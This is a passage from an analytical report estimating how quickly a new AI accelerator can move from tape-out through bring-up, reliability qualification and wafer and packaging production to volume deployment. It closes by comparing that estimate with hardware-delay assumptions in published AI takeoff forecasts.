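No sample may fail, except in the early-life test, where the number of failures allowed depends on the target. JEDEC also requires quick tests on a few samples, including tests of resistance to static electricity and to latch-up, a kind of short circuit inside the chip. A company must run these quick tests on every new design, even if it can rely on results from similar chips for much of the other testing.

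The company can run the tests at the same time on different samples, so qualification takes about as long as the slowest test, which is around 50 days including measurements between stages. Making enough samples can take longer than expected because JEDEC normally requires them to come from three nonconsecutive lots. The samples must also go through the full production process, including the usual screening.

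The five main long tests need 488 samples in all, plus those for early-life failures. That is a lot of accelerators to use up when each contains scarce HBM. JEDEC allows a company to use one lot if it has already qualified a family of similar chips on the same process, which would cut the number to 184. For a unique and expensive part, JEDEC allows a third of the usual sample size. Test equipment can also be an obstacle. If each accelerator draws a kilowatt, 231 of them need 231 kilowatts of power and cooling for six weeks, so the company has to prepare the boards and ovens in advance.

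The tests can catch a serious flaw that affects many chips, but they measure rare failures poorly. If 1% of chips were going to fail, the chance of seeing no failures among 231 would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%. A clean result therefore shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 1% of chips would fail under the same stress. That could still mean 800 failures among the 80,000 accelerators in OpenAI's first 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems.

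### How much ageing fits into 1,000 hours

The usual way to relate time in a hot test to time in use is the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature. The acceleration factor *A* is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

*A* = exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₛ)]

*T*ᵤ and *T*ₛ are the temperatures inside the chip in use and under stress, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a kind of failure depends on temperature. JEDEC uses 0.7 eV as its main example.

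For a test at 125 °C (398.15 K) and use at 55 °C (328.15 K), the reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by 0.000536. Multiplying by 0.7 and dividing by *k* gives 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

Accelerators usually run hotter than that. At 90 °C (363.15 K), the same calculation gives an exponent of 1.97 and an acceleration factor of only about 7.

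| Temperature inside the chip in use | Acceleration at 0.7 eV | 1,000 hours represents | Acceleration at 0.4 eV | 1,000 hours represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 78 | 8.9 years | 12 | 1.4 years |
| 70 °C | 26 | 3 years | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 90 °C | 7.1 | 10 months | 3.1 | 4 months |

The standard test is far too short to show that an accelerator running at 90 °C will last three years. It ages the chip 7.1 times faster than normal use, so it would have to run for about 3,700 hours, or five months. Testing at 150 °C would raise that to 24 times, but the extra heat might cause failures that would never happen in use, and the chip might not work at all at that temperature.

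Raising the voltage is often a better way to save time. JEDEC accepts that higher voltage speeds up many kinds of failure, including the breakdown of insulating layers, and can justify a shorter test. If higher voltage made a chip age another five times faster, a 1,000-hour test would take 200 hours. The actual speedup depends on the kind of failure, so engineers need earlier measurements from the same process to calculate it.

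A foundry with an established process has already tested special structures on its wafers for worn wires, damaged insulation and drifting transistors, and JEDEC doesn't require companies to repeat these tests for every new chip. If a new accelerator follows the foundry's design rules, these tests provide good evidence of how its transistors and wires will age. There is less evidence about the package, especially if its size or combination of parts is new.

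### What a company deploying its own chips could postpone

JESD47 is an industry standard that buyers and sellers agree to use. A company that sells chips usually has to satisfy customers who want to see the test results. A company that uses its chips in its own data centres can decide how much risk to take, but it can't claim to meet the standard if it skips required tests.

According to JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022), tests designed for known conditions of use are preferable to the default set. An AI company knows the temperature, humidity and workload in its data centres, so it is well placed to design such tests.

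The humidity test is easy to shorten. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130 °C as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C for parts that absorb moisture quickly. For packages with solder balls underneath, the 2018 standard suggests a gentler 11-day version, which is a month shorter than the 1,000-hour test. A company with dry, well-controlled data centres might postpone even the shortened test.

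It is less clear how much temperature cycling is needed. JEDEC assumes that damage to solder joints rises with the square of the temperature change, so 2,300 cycles of 100 °C do as much damage as 14,375 cycles of 40 °C. Its example of a server goes through only 44 of these smaller cycles in 11 years, which suggests a few hours of testing would be enough. But the example seems to count only the times when someone switches the server off. An accelerator also heats up and cools down as jobs start and stop. If its temperature swung by 40 °C ten times a day, it would reach 14,375 cycles in just under four years, and the full 2,300-cycle test would no longer look excessive.

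The 1,000-hour operating test is the most useful one to postpone, because it can run while the first chips are already in use. Suppose the test ages chips seven times as fast as normal use and starts on the day the first chips go into service in a data centre. If a flaw makes the chips fail after 200 days at 90 °C, the test would reveal it on day 28, 172 days before the chips in the data centre would fail. That is enough time for a full respin with priority treatment, but not for making a large number of replacements.

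This protection is weaker for failures that depend less on temperature. At an activation energy of 0.4 eV, the same flaw would show up on day 65, which leaves 135 days. Some kinds of transistor damage are worse at low temperatures, so the standard also includes a cold test. The company could gain more time by running its first chips at a lower temperature and voltage. Cooling them from 90 to 70 °C would make them age 3.7 times more slowly at 0.7 eV. Lowering the voltage would slow aging further, but the chips would run somewhat slower.

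Skipping the search for early failures would be riskier. Some chips contain small manufacturing defects that make them fail within weeks or months. Burn-in runs chips hot so that the weak ones fail before anyone installs them. *Industry-Standard Reliability Tests*, a reference page on common test methods, gives 48 to 168 hours at 125 °C for this test. JEDEC's targets for early failures range from 100 to 4,000 per million chips, or 8 to 320 failures among 80,000 accelerators.

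A few hundred bad chips matter most in a large training run, which spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators and can stop if any one of them fails. If 80,000 chips were working on one run and 320 of them failed over three months, the run would stop three or four times a day. Engineers would have to save its progress often and keep spare machines ready. Chip failures are less disruptive when serving a finished model to users, because each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips and other groups can take over its work.

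Chips that give wrong answers without stopping are a more serious problem, because they can corrupt a training run before anyone notices. The company could guard against both kinds of failure by burning in the chips after installation, running them hot for several days on calculations with known answers. Only chips that passed would get important work. The chips would do little useful work during burn-in, but they would not have to wait for space in a test oven.

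The worst case is a flaw shared by every chip, such as a solder joint that cracks after six months. Spare machines would not help, because the whole cluster would start to fail at about the same time. The company would lose the chips and the HBM in their packages, and wait months for replacements. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the value of a few extra weeks of computing power. The company could limit its losses by deploying the first few thousand chips immediately and installing the rest as test results came in.

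### Estimates for bring-up and qualification

The table covers a chip that needs no respin. The minimum and priority columns are for a company that deploys its own chips and finishes the longer tests afterwards.

| Stage | Physical minimum | Priority treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up | About 5 days | About 21 days | About 90 days |
| Qualification before first deployment | About 2 days | About 21 days | About 50 days |
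| Both, with overlap | About 7 days | About 28 days | About 90 days |

The minimum for qualification is a 48-hour burn-in. The priority figure allows 500 hours (about 21 days) of high-temperature operation, the lower end of the range in *Industry-Standard Reliability Tests*, which is also long enough for the 11-day humidity test. The priority figure assumes that these tests start a week after the first samples arrive, once engineers know that the chip runs reliably enough to test. In the ordinary case, the tests could start a month or so into bring-up and still finish by the time bring-up ends.

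Actual programmes can take longer than the ordinary estimate. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño in late August 2026, so that chip took longer if its samples arrived early in the year. A company willing to take the risk can start volume wafers before these tests finish.

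## What is the shortest schedule when the stages are combined?

If design took no time, a new accelerator could reach volume production in today's factories about 16 weeks after its specification was complete. This would require the foundry to prioritize every wafer and package, and the company to start volume wafers before testing the design. If only the samples got priority, reaching volume production would take 28 weeks. The physical minimum is about six weeks, but existing factories probably couldn't achieve it.

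### Cautious and at-risk schedules

*M* is the time from tape-out until the first masks are ready. The sample wafers then spend *W*ₛ in the factory and *P*ₛ in wafer testing and packaging. Bring-up takes *B* and qualification takes *Q*. The volume wafers spend *W*ᵥ and *P*ᵥ in the same two stages as the samples, usually longer because samples tend to get priority.

A cautious company starts its volume wafers only after the samples have passed every test:

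*T* = *M* + *W*ₛ + *P*ₛ + *B* + *Q* + *W*ᵥ + *P*ᵥ

*M* appears only once because the factory can use the same masks for the samples and the volume wafers. Some US government chips follow this schedule. According to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Production Runs*, a client can order production wafers only after a successful prototype and test phase, and the foundry then reuses the prototype's masks.

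In at-risk production, the company starts the volume wafers at the same time as the samples and releases the finished chips once the tests are over:

*T* = *M* + max[*W*ₛ + *P*ₛ + *B* + *Q*, *W*ᵥ + *P*ᵥ]

The first term in the brackets is the test branch and the second is the volume branch. The branches run at the same time, so only the longer one adds to the schedule.

Suppose, for illustration, that masks take 2 weeks, sample wafers 6, sample packaging 2, bring-up 2, qualification 8, volume wafers 14 and volume packaging 5. The cautious schedule runs these stages in sequence and takes 2 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 14 + 5 = 39 weeks. At-risk production runs the test branch (6 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 18 weeks) and the volume branch (14 + 5 = 19 weeks) in parallel once the masks are made, so it takes 2 + 19 = 21 weeks.

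The cautious schedule runs the two branches one after the other, so at-risk production always saves the length of the shorter branch, which is 18 weeks in this example.

A company can also compromise by starting the volume wafers some time *d* after the sample wafers:

*T* = *M* + max[*W*ₛ + *P*ₛ + *B* + *Q*, *d* + *W*ᵥ + *P*ᵥ]

This is at-risk production when *d* = 0 and the cautious schedule when *d* equals the whole test branch. A natural choice is to start the volume wafers on the day the first packaged samples arrive and switch on. This schedule would take 29 weeks in the example. The company would still be taking a risk, but it would avoid spending money on volume wafers for a chip that doesn't switch on.

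### The floors

The table applies these formulas to the central estimates for each stage, in days. Bring-up and qualification overlap, so the table uses their combined time instead of *B* + *Q*. The priority case has two columns because a foundry that rushes a few samples may not be willing to rush the whole order.

| | Physical minimum | Priority for everything | Priority for samples only | Ordinary treatment |
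|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Sample wafers, then packaging | 23 + 10 | 50 + 28 | 50 + 28 | 120 + 70 |
| Bring-up and qualification | 7 | 28 | 28 | 90 |
| Volume wafers, then packaging | 23 + 10 | 50 + 28 | 120 + 70 | 120 + 70 |
| **Time to first silicon** | **36** | **84** | **84** | **202** |
| **Volume production, at-risk** | **43** | **112** | **196** | **292** |
| Range for at-risk production | 34–53 | 93–149 | 155–284 | 250–382 |
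| Volume wafers start when samples arrive | 69 | 162 | 274 | 392 |
| Volume production, cautious | 76 | 190 | 302 | 482 |
| At-risk production with one full respin | 86 | 210 | 294 | 508 |

The ranges come from the low and high estimates for masks, wafers and packaging, with the time for bring-up and qualification held constant. The ranges are wide, so a difference of a week or two between cases means little.

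The totals end when the company can use the first volume chips. The rest of a large order arrives over the following weeks or months, as fast as the packaging line allows. Foundries often announce "production" earlier, when wafers enter the factory. Design & Reuse quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that production on a new process would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because of the time wafers spend in the factory.

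Real programmes are roughly consistent with the slower cases. Nvidia's Rubin took about 300 days from tape-out to first shipments. When Nvidia reported its second-quarter results in August 2026, it announced that Rubin was ramping into full production and that racks were running at partners including CoreWeave and Google. Assembling those racks takes time, so the chips must have been ready somewhat earlier. That would fit either at-risk production with ordinary treatment (292 days) or priority samples followed by ordinary volume wafers that start when the samples arrive (274 days).

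*TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (TrendForce, 2025) reports a TSMC executive's figure of three quarters, also about 274 days, from final design to mass production. His older figure of seven quarters is about 640 days, five months more than the cautious schedule with ordinary treatment. The extra five months would leave room for a metal-only respin. Jalapeño's planned 13 months to first deployment, about 395 days, is between the at-risk and cautious totals for ordinary treatment.

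These comparisons suggest that the ordinary totals are not wildly wrong. They can't confirm the estimates for individual stages, because one that is too long could offset another that is too short. The 112-day case can't be checked this way, because no company is known to have put a complete order for a large accelerator through masks, wafers and packaging at top priority.

### Which stage controls the schedule

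If samples and volume wafers get the same treatment, they leave the packaging line at about the same time, and the volume chips then wait for the samples to pass their tests. This happens in three of the four cases, where the at-risk total is the sum of the times for masks, wafers, packaging and tests. Wafer processing takes the longest in all three.

The volume chips don't need to be ready that early. The company could start its volume wafers 28 days after the samples without delaying the finish if everything gets priority, or 90 days after with ordinary treatment. The samples would still be in the factory then, but the company would have time to catch a layout mistake or measure transistors on partly finished wafers.

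If only the samples get priority, the volume branch takes 190 days and the test branch only 106. Bring-up and qualification could therefore take 84 days longer without adding to the total. With that extra time, they could include the full 90-day ordinary test programme, so cutting the tests short would not shorten the schedule.

The next table shows how many days at-risk production would save if one stage took half as long. Where a stage has separate times for samples and volume, both are halved.

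| Stage that takes half as long | Physical minimum | Priority for everything | Priority for samples only | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wafer processing | 11.5 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Wafer testing and packaging | 5 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| Bring-up and qualification | 3.5 | 14 | 0 | 45 |

Halving wafer processing time shortens the total schedule the most in every case, but by less than a third. Making masks faster hardly helps. Packaging deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if the chip has priority at every stage, halving packaging time would save as much as halving test time.

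If only the samples had priority, speeding up the volume wafers would shorten the schedule until they took about 36 days instead of 120. Beyond that point, the test branch would be the longer branch, and shortening the schedule further would also require faster samples or tests. Speeding up only the sample wafers would not make volume production start any sooner, but the company would learn earlier whether the design worked.

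The cautious schedule includes the time for wafer processing and packaging twice. Halving wafer processing time would save 50 days with priority for everything, 85 with priority for samples only and 120 with ordinary treatment. The largest available saving comes from switching to at-risk production, which would save 78, 106 and 190 days in the same three cases. This switch needs no new technology, but the manufacturer must be willing to lose some wafers.

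### What one respin adds

A full respin adds 98 days if the samples get priority and 216 if they don't, including the two weeks allowed earlier for finding and correcting the fault. The physical minimum in the table is a delay of 43 days, which includes only one week for that work.

With priority for everything, one full respin raises the total from 112 days to 210. If only the samples get priority, a respin also adds 98 days, raising the total from 196 to 294. Giving the samples priority saves about four weeks if the design works the first time, because the volume chips would otherwise have to wait for the tests. It saves much more time if the design is faulty, because the company learns of the fault nearly four months sooner.

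A metal-only respin, which changes just the wiring, adds 73 days if everything has priority. At-risk production can shorten the delay if the volume wafers move more slowly than the samples. Suppose the samples have priority, the volume wafers don't, and the company tapes out corrected wiring on day 98. The new masks are ready on day 104. If the transistor layers take the first half of the factory time, a volume wafer that started on day 44 is ready for its wiring that day. It can get the corrected wiring, leave the factory on day 164 and finish packaging on day 234, a delay of 38 days.

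Volume wafers started before day 44 would already carry some of the faulty wiring. To limit the loss, the company could pause part of the order after the transistor layers until bring-up had found the worst faults. It would finish the rest without pausing, in case the design was sound.

Assuming near-perfect logic verification leaves a 30% chance of a respin, the expected delay is 24 days with priority treatment, which would raise the expected time to volume production from 112 days to about 136. In Siemens' 2026 survey, 95% of projects needed another version. At that rate, the expected time would be about 193 days. Faults in first silicon could therefore delay an urgent project by almost as much time as priority treatment saves across all of manufacturing.

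### What at-risk production costs if the design is wrong

Nvidia's Blackwell gives some idea of the losses. Nvidia recorded provisions of $908 million for inventory and excess purchase commitments in the quarter to 28 July 2024, and $1.3 billion for the half-year, which it attributed primarily to low-yielding Blackwell material. Not all of this was for Blackwell, since provisions in the same quarter a year earlier were $576 million.

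Nvidia had this material on its books before Blackwell's production ramp began, so it had evidently committed to a lot of wafers and parts before the corrected mask was in use. The $908 million was about 3% of that quarter's $30 billion revenue, and Nvidia still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the first quarter of the ramp. A start-up with one product might not have survived the same loss.

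TechCentral reports that Huang called the problem a design flaw and said Nvidia was fully to blame. He also said that a Blackwell computer needed seven newly designed types of chip, all of which had to enter production together. If each type had an independent 90% chance of being good enough the first time, the chance that all seven would be is only 48%. A fault in one could leave a company with large stocks of the other six and no computers to install them in.

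A smaller programme ordering 80,000 accelerators would need about 2,670 wafers, at 30 working dies per wafer. Futurum gives a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for a wafer on an advanced process, so scrapping all the wafers would cost an estimated $53 million to $80 million.

Scrapping finished packages would cost much more. HBM makes up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading chips, so the processor wafers account for at most a third, and the total loss would be at least $160 million to $240 million. Replacing the memory might also take more than six months, so a bad batch could delay the corrected chip as well.

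The company can avoid much of this risk by starting the wafers early but waiting to package them. If only the samples get priority, the tests finish on day 112 and the volume wafers don't leave the factory until day 126. The company would know whether the design was sound before it used any HBM, and waiting for the results would not lengthen the schedule.

With priority for everything, the volume wafers are ready on day 56, four weeks before the first packaged samples. If the company held them until bring-up ended on day 105, volume production would begin on day 133 instead of day 112. That three-week delay is a small drawback when memory is scarce. A company with plenty of memory might package the wafers straight away.

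Whether to start volume wafers early depends on the value of time. Let *p* be the chance that a fault makes the early material useless, *C* the cost of that material and *D* the number of days that at-risk production saves. If the second version works, a company that starts volume wafers early both times saves *D* days whether or not the first version failed. At-risk production is then worthwhile if each day is worth more than *pC*/*D*.

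The table gives this break-even value for 80,000 accelerators. The 30% column assumes near-perfect logic verification, and the 95% column uses the survey's odds. Both columns assume that every respin is a total loss, which is too pessimistic because some faults only lower the yield and some wafers can still be given corrected wiring.

| Material at risk | Days saved | Break-even value of a day at 30% | Break-even value of a day at 95% |
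|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers only, priority for samples only | 106 | $0.15–0.23 million | $0.5–0.7 million |
| Complete packages, priority for everything | 78 | $0.6–0.9 million | $2.0–2.9 million |

If each accelerator earned $1 an hour, an invented figure, the 80,000 would bring in $1.9 million a day. At-risk production would then be worth it in every case except complete packages at the survey's odds. Besides avoiding respins, better verification therefore makes it cheaper to start volume production early.

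Companies already pay similar amounts for speed. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, reports a JPMorgan analyst's claim that TSMC's customers offer premiums of up to 100% for expedited production. Doubling the price of 2,670 wafers would add $53 million to $80 million. If that bought priority for the whole order, including packaging, it would save 84 days at $0.6 million to $1 million per day. The foundry might well charge more for packaging, which is scarcer than wafers.

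A participant in the SemiWiki forum thread *Durations of process steps?* reported paying TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get samples of a 5-nanometre chip ten days sooner. The fee was less than 20% of the cost of the masks. Another participant suggested that production teams charge such fees partly to discourage hot lots (batches given priority in the factory), so the fee may be more than the disruption costs the factory.

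### Why no existing factory may reach the physical minimum

Adding the shortest time for each stage gives a lower bound on the total, but there may be no single factory that can achieve it. Suppose factory A takes 40 days to make wafers and 30 to package them, while factory B takes 50 and 20. Each factory needs 70 days in total, but the shortest times add up to 60. A company could reach 60 days only by sending A's wafers to B for packaging, if B accepted them and had capacity.

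That kind of exchange is sometimes possible between wafers and packaging, but not within wafer processing. A design follows one foundry's rules, and its wafers can't be sent to one company for the fastest etching and another for the fastest lithography. A roadmap's best time per layer may also be based on fewer measurements or simpler layers than a particular accelerator needs.

Van Gerven reported that Rapidus is targeting 15 days for hot lots. Combined with the other minimum stages, that would bring at-risk production down to 35 days. No company could buy that combination today, because the 15 days is still only a target and the packaging estimate is for a small lot on an established CoWoS line.

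The fastest known example is also much slower than the minimum. In *Durations of process steps?*, the participant who paid $2.5 million said the lot took about two months to get through the line. TSMC offered at least two cheaper levels of priority, so this was probably close to the fastest service available. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* puts a modern TSMC 5-nanometre design at about 81 masks. At that count, two months works out to roughly 0.74 days per layer, compared with the 0.26 or so assumed in the physical minimum.

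This is one forum member's account of one lot, and the member did not know exactly where the time was saved. Still, it suggests that 50 days for priority wafers may be slightly optimistic. If the whole order took 60 days instead, at-risk production with priority for everything would take 122 days. According to the thread, only a few such slots are available each month, so the foundry would have to make an exception to give thousands of wafers this priority.

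A factory also has to trade speed against volume, because both depend on the same machines. By Little's law, the average time a wafer spends in a factory equals the number of wafers inside divided by the number that start each day. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* describes a factory that holds 12,000 lots and processes 4,000 a month, so each lot takes three months. A factory that starts 40,000 wafers a month and takes 120 days to finish each one holds about 160,000 wafers. To finish each wafer in 23 days at the same output, it could hold only about 31,000.

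Without queues of waiting wafers, some machines would sit idle whenever another broke down, and output would fall unless the factory had spare machines. The minimum schedule therefore applies either to a few samples in a busy factory or to a larger order in a mostly empty one. A government or a very rich customer could arrange the larger order by paying a foundry to turn other work away.

Even in an empty factory, the machines might not be interchangeable. SemiAnalysis notes that factories test a mask on several EUV machines and may then use it only on the one that gives the best yield or the most manageable defects. In volume production, every wafer that needs that mask would have to wait for the same machine. Using other machines too would shorten the wait but could produce fewer working chips.

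According to Semiconductor Engineering, cycle time is longest when a process is new and falls as it matures. The most advanced process usually makes the best accelerators, but an older one may take less time. A company that wanted chips as soon as possible might choose the older process and accept lower performance, much as it might choose memory and packaging already in production.

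## What delays do published estimates assume?

Published estimates of the delay between a new chip design and its use range from zero to about five years. Most of that variation arises because the estimates measure between different events or because some include the time to build a factory. For a new design on an existing process, the comparable estimates are roughly seven to ten months from tape-out to volume production. That is close to the 292 days calculated earlier for normal priority, and much longer than the 112 days when everything gets priority.

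### Forethought's time lags

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve AI faster still. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops that could drive this process and gives each its own time lag.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning |
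| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, "many months" to print new chips |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories |

The lags start once AI has done the research, so they exclude design time. The "many months" lag ends when factories have produced a stock of new chips, which is later than the first saleable unit. Forethought gives no figure for this lag, so "many months" is consistent with almost any of the totals calculated earlier, from under four months to almost ten.

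In an appendix, Forethought adds that factories can often start printing new chip designs without delay. This is consistent with "many months" because it describes when printing starts, and the chips are ready later. The claim is nearly right for a company that already has factory capacity, since the first masks take only one or two weeks. ASML's research has a longer lag because its new lithography machines must be built and installed before printing begins.

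Forethought expects the software loop to start first, partly because its lag is the shortest. The difference in lags depends heavily on how foundries treat the new chips. With ordinary treatment, a new chip takes about three times as long as training a new model, but with priority for everything, it takes only about three weeks longer. Even then, software would probably come first, because fine-tuning is much quicker than either and Forethought expects software research to be easier to automate.

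### Davidson's one-year delay

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates the transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median length of this transition was about three years. The simulation includes a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips.

The model's online version sets this delay at one year, with zero and 2.5 years as alternatives. Zero is for a new design that existing production lines can make, and 2.5 years is for an improvement that needs a new factory. The one-year figure averages over both kinds of improvement, so individual chips need not take one year. If it is a simple weighted average of zero and 2.5, then 40% of improvements need a new factory.

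Descriptions of the model differ on when the delay ends. In the online version, it ends at a chip's commercial release. The full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, describes an optional lag between designing new chips and beginning to manufacture them. In a footnote to the summary, Davidson describes a delay until state-of-the-art chips are produced.

The first usable volume chips come 106 to 280 days after the first wafers start, depending on priority. The one-year delay already includes that time if it ends at commercial release, but if it ends when manufacturing begins, the full delay is about 15 to 21 months.

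A delay of zero is reasonable for the time until manufacturing begins but impossible for the time until commercial release. Replacing zero with 112 days, while keeping its 40% weight, would raise the average from 12 months to about 14. Using the 292 days for ordinary treatment instead would raise the average to about 18 months.

Including new factories in the delay makes sense for the kind of progress Davidson models. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates, based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022, that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings in computation per dollar. Those GPUs improved through smaller transistors as well as better designs. A forecaster who used the same rate of improvement with no factory delay would attribute gains to design alone when they also needed new manufacturing processes.

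According to the report, specialising chips for AI on existing processes matters more over short periods, while new kinds of computing matter more over long ones. An accelerator designed by AI next week would be a specialised chip made on an existing process, so it could arrive much sooner than Davidson's average, but the improvement might also be smaller.

The hardware delay is not among the seven parameters that Davidson lists as most important for takeoff speed, but it could still matter a great deal for hardware if designs improved very quickly. In the median simulation, computation per dollar doubles every 0.3 years by the last year before full automation. If designs improved at that rate, a chip released a year after its design would be about a tenth as good as the newest design, and one released after 112 days would be about half as good.

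### AI 2027 and Epoch AI

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects how much computing power those companies would have. Two of its assumptions imply a delay between a chip's design and its use, though the forecast does not state one explicitly.

One published estimate assumes that hardware invented in mid-to-late 2027 will be manufactured and in wide use in 2028. If a typical invention dates from September 2027 and wide use begins in mid-2028, the delay is about nine months. The wording also allows delays from a few weeks to about a year and a half.

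The other assumption, in Romeo Dean's projection, is that the leading AI company uses a specialised chip of its own design from the first quarter of 2027. The chip is made on a 3-nanometre process and has about 60 times the silicon area of Nvidia's H100. To have such chips by the end of March 2027, the company would have to tape out by mid-June 2026 with ordinary treatment, or by early December 2026 with priority at every stage.

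In the scenario, AI does not become a superhuman coder until the first quarter of 2027, so it could not have designed the earliest of these chips. However, the forecast also uses the chip as a unit of memory bandwidth, so the figures for early 2027 may not mean that thousands of the chips would be in service by then.

An error of several months in the assumed delay would change the forecast very little, because Romeo Dean expects automated chip design to raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 by only about 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. The gain is small because the scenario's AI researchers mostly work on other problems and hardware improvements get steadily harder to find.

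The forecast cited OpenAI's plan to design its first chip in 2025 as an early sign of this trend. OpenAI taped out the chip, Jalapeño, that November, but most of its planned output falls at the end of 2027, nearly a year after the forecast's start date for the in-house chip.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long an AI company must wait for more computing power as its purchases grow. It puts the wait at about half a year for buying GPUs worth $30 million to $1 billion, one to two years for a new data centre, two years for a major factory upgrade, and four to five years for a new leading-edge factory.

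The half-year delay applies to GPUs that have already been designed and tested. It is close to the 190 days that ordinary wafer production and packaging take, which is roughly how long a buyer would wait if the supplier started making the chips only after receiving the order. The match may be a coincidence, because suppliers can fill some orders from stock, while other buyers have to wait for factory capacity.

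Epoch AI's economic model in *GATE* (2025) includes hardware research and the limits that supply chains and heat dissipation place on the expansion of computing power. These limits can't be converted into a delay for a new design. A factory might deliver the first new chips after four months but need years to increase its output much, or it might take a year to deliver the first chip of a new design despite having plenty of capacity.

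### Industry lead times

The Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA), a trade group, explains delivery times to buyers in *Understanding Lead Times*. It estimates that the whole manufacturing cycle takes 12 weeks on average for simpler cases and more than six months for complex ones. The cycle includes wafer processing, assembly, testing and transport between them, but not design, masks, bring-up or qualification.

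The short end of that range is for chips with far fewer layers than an accelerator has. At ECIA's rate of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, 80 to 100 layers take 80 to 150 days. Assembly and testing add four to eight weeks, for a total of 108 to 206 days. The earlier estimate of 190 days for ordinary wafers and packaging is near the top of this range.

These figures provide less independent support than they seem to. ECIA's rate per layer is the same as Leachman's average from 2017, and its layer counts match the 2017 estimates that EmbeddedRelated cites. The trade group probably repeated the older estimates instead of measuring current factories.

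A lead time can also be much shorter than the manufacturing cycle. ECIA explains that suppliers fill many orders from finished stock, or from completed wafers that need only assembly and testing. A new accelerator has no such stock, so its first buyers must wait for the whole cycle. During a shortage they may wait longer, because wafers also queue before entering the factory.

A mid-1990s rule of thumb for complex new microprocessors covers more of the process, allowing one year from tape-out to volume shipments of complete systems. Most designs that took much less time were simple chips or modifications of existing ones. Nvidia's Rubin took about ten months from tape-out to first shipments, and OpenAI planned about 13 months to first deployment for Jalapeño. Faster design tools have evidently not shortened the period after tape-out much in thirty years, although chips have become far more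 complicated.

### A chip architect's forecast of six to nine months

In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026), Shibo Chen predicts that chip development could take a third as long as it does today and that many advanced chips will take six to nine months. Chen, a senior architect at the AI accelerator designer Tenstorrent, reports that teams can now often take days to fix design problems that used to take weeks or even a full quarter.

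His essay doesn't say whether the six to nine months end at tape-out, first silicon or volume production. A forecast of six to nine months to tape-out would not be surprising, since OpenAI took nine months from first RTL to tape-out. If the period includes the ramp to volume production, the time left for design depends on how long the foundry takes.

| | Priority for everything | Priority for samples only | Ordinary treatment |
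|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out to volume production | 112 days | 196 days | 292 days |
| Left for design in six months | 71 days | None | None |
| Left for design in nine months | 162 days | 78 days | None |

At ordinary priority, even instant design would miss the nine-month target by almost three weeks. A six-month schedule would require priority for the whole order, and design would have to be finished in about ten weeks. Either schedule would also require at-risk production and no respin.

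Chen also says that the turnaround for test chips is moving from months towards days. He may mean reprogrammable chips or other small-scale hardware that engineers use to test part of a design, since he describes teams replacing slow, expensive hardware with cheaper, more iterative methods. He can't mean new leading-edge chips from a foundry, because those physically need at least 36 days to reach first silicon.

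Wong and colleagues report that design teams are under pressure to cut validation from years to months, and that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. Chen expects faster design to expose production constraints sooner, and says reliable factory capacity will help decide which chip companies succeed.

### The estimates on one scale

The table compares the published figures.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Design included? | New process or factory? | Length | Basis |
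|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, new designs | Design ready | Printing starts | No | No | Often no delay | Qualitative judgement |
| Forethought, new chips | New technology ready to print | Stock of chips printed | No | No new factory | "Many months" | Qualitative judgement |
| Davidson's model | Design ready | Manufacturing starts or chip is released | No | Average of cases with and without | 1 year (0 to 2.5) | Assumption about the mix of improvements |
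| Romeo Dean | Invention in 2027 | Wide use in 2028 | No | Unspecified | About 9 months, inferred | Scenario |
| Epoch AI, GPUs | Decision to buy | GPUs available | No | No | About 6 months | Estimate of purchasing lead times |
| Epoch AI, new factory | Decision to build | Factory available | No | Yes | 4 to 5 years | Estimate of construction lead times |
| ECIA | Wafers start | Chips tested | No | No | 12 weeks to over 6 months | Industry guidance, partly from older estimates |
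| Chen | Development starts | Unspecified | Yes | Unspecified | 6 to 9 months | Engineer's forecast |

ECIA's and Epoch AI's figures for existing factories leave out masks, which take about 12 days with ordinary treatment, and the 90 days of bring-up and qualification. Adding these 102 days gives a time from tape-out to volume production of 210 to 308 days for an accelerator at ECIA's rates and about 285 days for Epoch AI's GPU purchase. The earlier calculation gave 292 days, with a range of 250 to 382.

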